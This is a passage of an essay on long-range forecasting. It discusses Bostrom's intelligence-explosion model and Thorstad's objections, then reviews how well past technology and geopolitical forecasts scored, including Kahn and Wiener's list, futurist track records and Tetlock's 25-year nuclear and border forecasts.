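If AI systems start doing AI research, past trends may be a poor guide because progress could speed up. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom represented it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once machines do the designing, the effort they put in grows with their intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence. Intelligence then becomes infinite at a definite date, much like the chips of Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and would be infinite at 18 months.

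The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human level and objects only to these assumptions about growth. Rapid growth often stops. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bostrom's case for falling difficulty rested partly on the assumption that computing power had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much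 research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This is a good reply to Bostrom because it shows that the difficulty was rising.

The same figures don't rule out an explosion, however. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15%:

18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

If AI systems did the research, and doubling the computing power doubled their number, research effort would double while difficulty rose by 15%, so progress would accelerate. Progress would slow only if doubling the computing power produced less than 15% more useful research.

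That could easily happen, for a reason Thorstad also gives. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process goes only ten times faster. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to be made, power stations to be built and long experiments to finish. The bottlenecks Caplan describes pose the same problem for Hanson's monthly doubling. Nobody has measured how much of AI research is spent waiting rather than thinking.

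Thorstad's last argument is that huge increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess, whether the gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Each additional 400 points of rating lead multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the same improvement can be linear in rating points but exponential in that ratio. Thorstad fairly answers that people who predict an explosion should first say what they are measuring. Hardly anyone will believe them if they mean that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on a chip might suggest.

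### Why the dates still differ by decades

Some forecasters expect human-level AI before 2030 and others after 2050, partly because they define it differently. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what most people can do. A machine that matched the best experts in every field might come years later, and one that could also replace plumbers and nurses would need capable robots.

Forecasters also choose different trends to extend. Some start from time horizons or benchmark scores and see a quantity that doubles every few months. Others start from economic history, in which electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change how most people worked, and growth in rich countries hardly sped up. Both groups extrapolate from real data, and they have no agreed way to decide which data are more relevant to a technology that might do research by itself.

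Money makes the gap wider. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If a training run costs $1 billion and that growth continues for ten years, the last run will cost

$1 billion × 2.4^10 ≈ $6 trillion

which is about a fifth of what the American economy produces in a year. Growth in spending must therefore slow, probably within about a decade. Forecasters who think AI will reach human level before then tend to give early dates. If it doesn't, progress will have to depend more on cheaper chips and better methods. Methods have been improving quickly too. Other researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance from a language model had halved about every eight months. But people find better methods partly by running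 large and expensive experiments, so this progress may also slow once spending does. Forecasters who expect both to slow may put human-level AI decades later.

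## Long-range forecasts scored in bulk

People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets did reach space, and they remember Rutherford's "moonshine" because other physicists soon released the energy of the atom. Hardly anyone remembers the equally confident forecasts that led nowhere. Famous cases are therefore poor evidence of how often long-range forecasting works, since people picked them after learning how things turned out. If 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, the number who get all five right will be about

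1,000 / 2^5 ≈ 31

A historian who studied only those 31 would conclude that they had remarkable foresight. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a long list written before anyone knew the outcomes.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was an American strategist known for his work on nuclear war. The book drew on five years of research at the Hudson Institute, which he had co-founded, and listed a hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

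### The hundred innovations

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what the authors had been thinking. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred items met this standard. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields.

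The panel's highest-rated items included the widespread use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. Two of the four lowest-rated items were about human hibernation, and another was cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted these scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. That could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or only that they considered that many of them likely. Muehlhauser settled the question with the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the authors would have accepted even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between

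1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17% and 5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

If those 25 were less likely than the first hundred, each of the hundred had to be more than 83% likely. Kahn and Wiener should therefore have expected at least 83 successes, and they got about 45. They wrote that they weren't trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future", which is hard to reconcile with a list of things they called very likely.

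So they were badly overconfident. It is much harder to say whether they were also unskilled, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items. Without that comparison, 45% could be an impressive result or a poor one.

### How the wording decides the score

Another of the four worst-rated items was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and other purposes. But between 1965 and 1988 the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, including some to dig a reservoir, create underground storage and put out burning gas wells. The forecast was right if it meant that somebody would use nuclear explosives this way before 2000, but wrong if it meant that the practice would be common or would last.

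One of the four best-rated items has the opposite problem. It predicted multiple uses for lasers and named eight, including cutting, welding, communication and power transmission. Lasers do most of these things, but hardly anyone transmits power with them. The panel evidently gave credit for the general idea, but a judge who required all eight uses would have marked the prediction wrong.

The experts disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. New exercises appear every year, so that forecast was almost certain to come true unless "new" means more than a fashion.

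### Why computing came out ahead

Albright concluded that forecasters should look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, especially falling costs. Cheaper components let more people experiment, and the improvements they make keep the trend going. The reasoning behind Wright's law is similar.

Other researchers have also found that forecasts about computing are more accurate. Fye (2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but couldn't explain the difference from the data. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed 1990s forecasts of the military technology that would exist by 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those that act physically on people or objects.

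The computing forecasts may have scored well just because computing advanced quickly. The economist John Kay, looking back at Kahn and Wiener's book, noted that anyone in 1966 who extended the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little. All hundred of Kahn and Wiener's items predict that something new will arrive, and such a list scores well wherever progress is fast, even if the forecasters are equally optimistic about every field and have no special understanding of any. To show that computing is more predictable, and not just faster, researchers would need to score forecasts of what computers would *not* be able to do by 2000.

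Kay also mentions automated grocery and department stores, which he thought were technically feasible but unwanted. Forecasters can't use physics and engineering to predict whether people will want something, as the Moon base showed.

### What old forecasts leave out

In 2019 Muehlhauser published a wider review for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts because the effects of its grants may take decades to appear. He found that past forecasting exercises provide very little evidence on this question.

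The most basic problem is vagueness. One 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no stated level of accuracy. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as that store, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

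Some forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 ppm by 2000, about 3% above the actual level of about 370. But the level in 1972 was already about 327 ppm, so the forecast rise of 53 ppm was about 23% larger than the actual rise of 43. The forecast was still much more accurate than assuming no change.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

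Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50% confidence, which would be good, or 90%, which would be terrible. They rarely came with a baseline either, so a forecaster could look skilled by predicting only easy things. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody planned to check their answers. If one group did better, the studies weren't designed to find out why.

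Muehlhauser's last worry was that other people's forecasts may not resemble the ones Open Philanthropy has to make. He had commissioned a study of old forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This produced odd results for forecasts that were about something else, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

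### "Fine" or very poor

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach to a question from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if one doesn't just select those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they owed their fame to their stories. Karnofsky's *the track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes how the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and scored the hundreds of predictions it found.

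Asimov got about half of his predictions for at least 30 years ahead right, and many of the correct ones weren't obvious when he made them. In 1964, for example, he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's success rate on such long-range predictions was similar, though Karnofsky found his correct ones less impressive. Heinlein's was about 35%, and Karnofsky thought many of his correct predictions were either obvious or hard to interpret. Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person would at any unfamiliar task.

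Gavin Leech, one of the scorers, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised that it had come true under a different name. Correct forecasts can sound absurd even to someone living after they came true, which is a good reason not to use absurdity as a test.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict a few months later. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. By his count, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead.

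The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. Kurzweil is the only forecaster in both, and Karnofsky and Luu disagree about his record. Karnofsky relied on two earlier assessments that rated Kurzweil's predictions as true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false or false. He counted "weakly true" as a success and called the record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objected that a "weakly true" prediction is false as written.

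This choice can change a score greatly. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but when Luu scored the list of predictions that one article cited for this figure, only 7% were right. Lenient scoring also helped Steve Yegge, a software engineer whom Luu admired as a forecaster. Yegge's predictions scored 4.5 out of 9 (50%) as written, and between 7 and 8 (78 to 89%) with the generous scoring that futurists usually get.

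Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether bold predictions about the distant future are ever worth taking seriously, so a success rate of one in two, or even one in three, is encouraging. Luu was looking for methods that people can rely on, which rules out any that fail nine times in ten.

Luu's strict scoring is the better guide for anyone who has to act on a forecast's details, but his low percentages don't prove a lack of skill. If a prediction is so specific that a guess would be right 1% of the time, being right 10% of the time is a considerable achievement. Karnofsky admits he had no clear benchmark for "fine", and Luu had none for "poor".

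Luu also found that the good forecasters knew a subject in depth and studied their own mistakes. Forecasters who applied one or two big ideas to everything, such as exponential progress or environmental collapse, generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil argued that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon be rising by more than a year. Luu points out that the real rise, which Kurzweil could easily have checked, was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and was slowing.

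The evidence for his advice is weak, though the advice sounds sensible. None of the futurists on the Wikipedia list had a good record, so he picked his successful forecasters from memory. He acknowledges that this may have introduced biases, one of which is selection in hindsight.

### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had avoided most of these problems almost by accident. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some experts about events up to 25 years ahead, as a sideline to a much larger study of short-term forecasts. The last forecast period ended in 2022. The results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

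The forecasters gave a probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some specialised in the subject they were asked about, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

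Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions, in which between 5 and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. They wanted questions that forecasters had some chance of answering, and nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead. They also left out countries like Iceland, which would have made the task too easy.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

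Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always gives change a probability of 0% gets an average score equal to the share of cases that changed. A tougher baseline is to use that share as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known it in advance.

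| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the event happened | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Brier score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score for always giving the true overall rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Specialists' AUC | 0.97 | about 0.75 |
| Generalists' AUC | 0.89 | about 0.75 |

The last two rows come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same researchers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened has a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about an event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so a forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same AUC.

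In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists ranked about 3 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, and generalists about 11. On borders, both groups got about 25 wrong. The specialists' AUC on nuclear weapons was 0.98 at 5 years and about 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups.

Across all three periods, when the specialists put a country's chance of declaring a bomb above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they weren't simply predicting bombs more often.

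This was a surprise, especially to Tetlock, who had written in a 2015 book that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested why expertise helped more with forecasting nuclear proliferation than border changes. In his view, expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody already knows them. Specialists can keep track of the materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons for expertise to help as much.

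The result is more fragile than its AUC of 0.97 makes it look. The five successes on nuclear weapons involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. The third is India, whose tests in 1998 prompted Pakistan's a few weeks later. The wording also mattered here, because India and Israel hadn't declared a bomb and so were both initially counted as countries without one.

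The scores also depend on a single course of history. On average, the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of declaring a bomb within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 46%. If Iran had done so, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. But in 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, against the generalists' 18%. They scored better because no war happened, and one war would have reversed the result.

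Most forecasters also struggled to work out how a risk accumulates over time. A constant risk of 10% in each five-year period adds up to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than a constant risk would imply, although the specialists on nuclear weapons came closest.

Better evidence will take a long time to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with questions extending as far as 2100, but those scored so far covered only about three years. They include questions about AI and the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which both experts and superforecasters expected to be lower by 2024 than it was. Tetlock's remaining questions are about nuclear war by 2047 and by 2097. Specialists put the probability of nuclear war by 2097 at 40% and generalists put it at 42%, so knowing which group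 did better over the first 25 years doesn't help much in choosing between their forecasts.

### Theory against judgement

None of these studies tests whether forecasts derived from a well-tested theory do better than forecasts from judgement or trends. Fye comes closest for technology, and found that quantitative methods were best at predicting *when* something would happen, while experts were best at predicting *whether* it would. But a quantitative method can be a trend line through past prices or a calculation from the laws of motion, so this doesn't isolate the effect of theory. Muehlhauser also found the study's baseline unconvincing. The study of cost forecasts for energy technologies compared trends with experts, and the review of old climate models compared theory with an assumption of no change.

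Tetlock's data weakly suggest that theory can make forecasts worse. The political scientist Etel Solingen conjectured that the generalists had reasoned from neorealism, a theory of international relations in which no higher authority protects states, so each must look after its own security. The theory implies that many threatened countries will eventually want the bomb, much as Kennedy feared in 1963. Tetlock and colleagues identified eight countries that would have worried a neorealist but never declared a bomb, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists did for six of the eight.

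But the generalists seem to have been less sure about everything rather than misled by a theory, which is a simpler explanation of the same figures. Averaged over the eight countries, the generalists gave about 19% and the specialists about 15%. For the twelve other places that stayed without a declared bomb, which neorealism doesn't single out, the generalists gave 8% and the specialists 4%, so the gap was about four points in both groups. Neorealism isn't a powerful theory in any case, since nobody has tested it over nearly as wide a range of conditions as physicists have tested theirs.

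A proper comparison would give the same questions, including limit forecasts and conditional forecasts, to people working from theory, people extending trends and people using their judgement. The existing lists contain few forecasts of either kind. Kahn and Wiener's items are all inventions due by a certain date, and physics helps least with dates. Heinlein did make a limit forecast, that nobody would travel through time. The scorers marked it correct, and Karnofsky dismissed it as too obvious to count for much.
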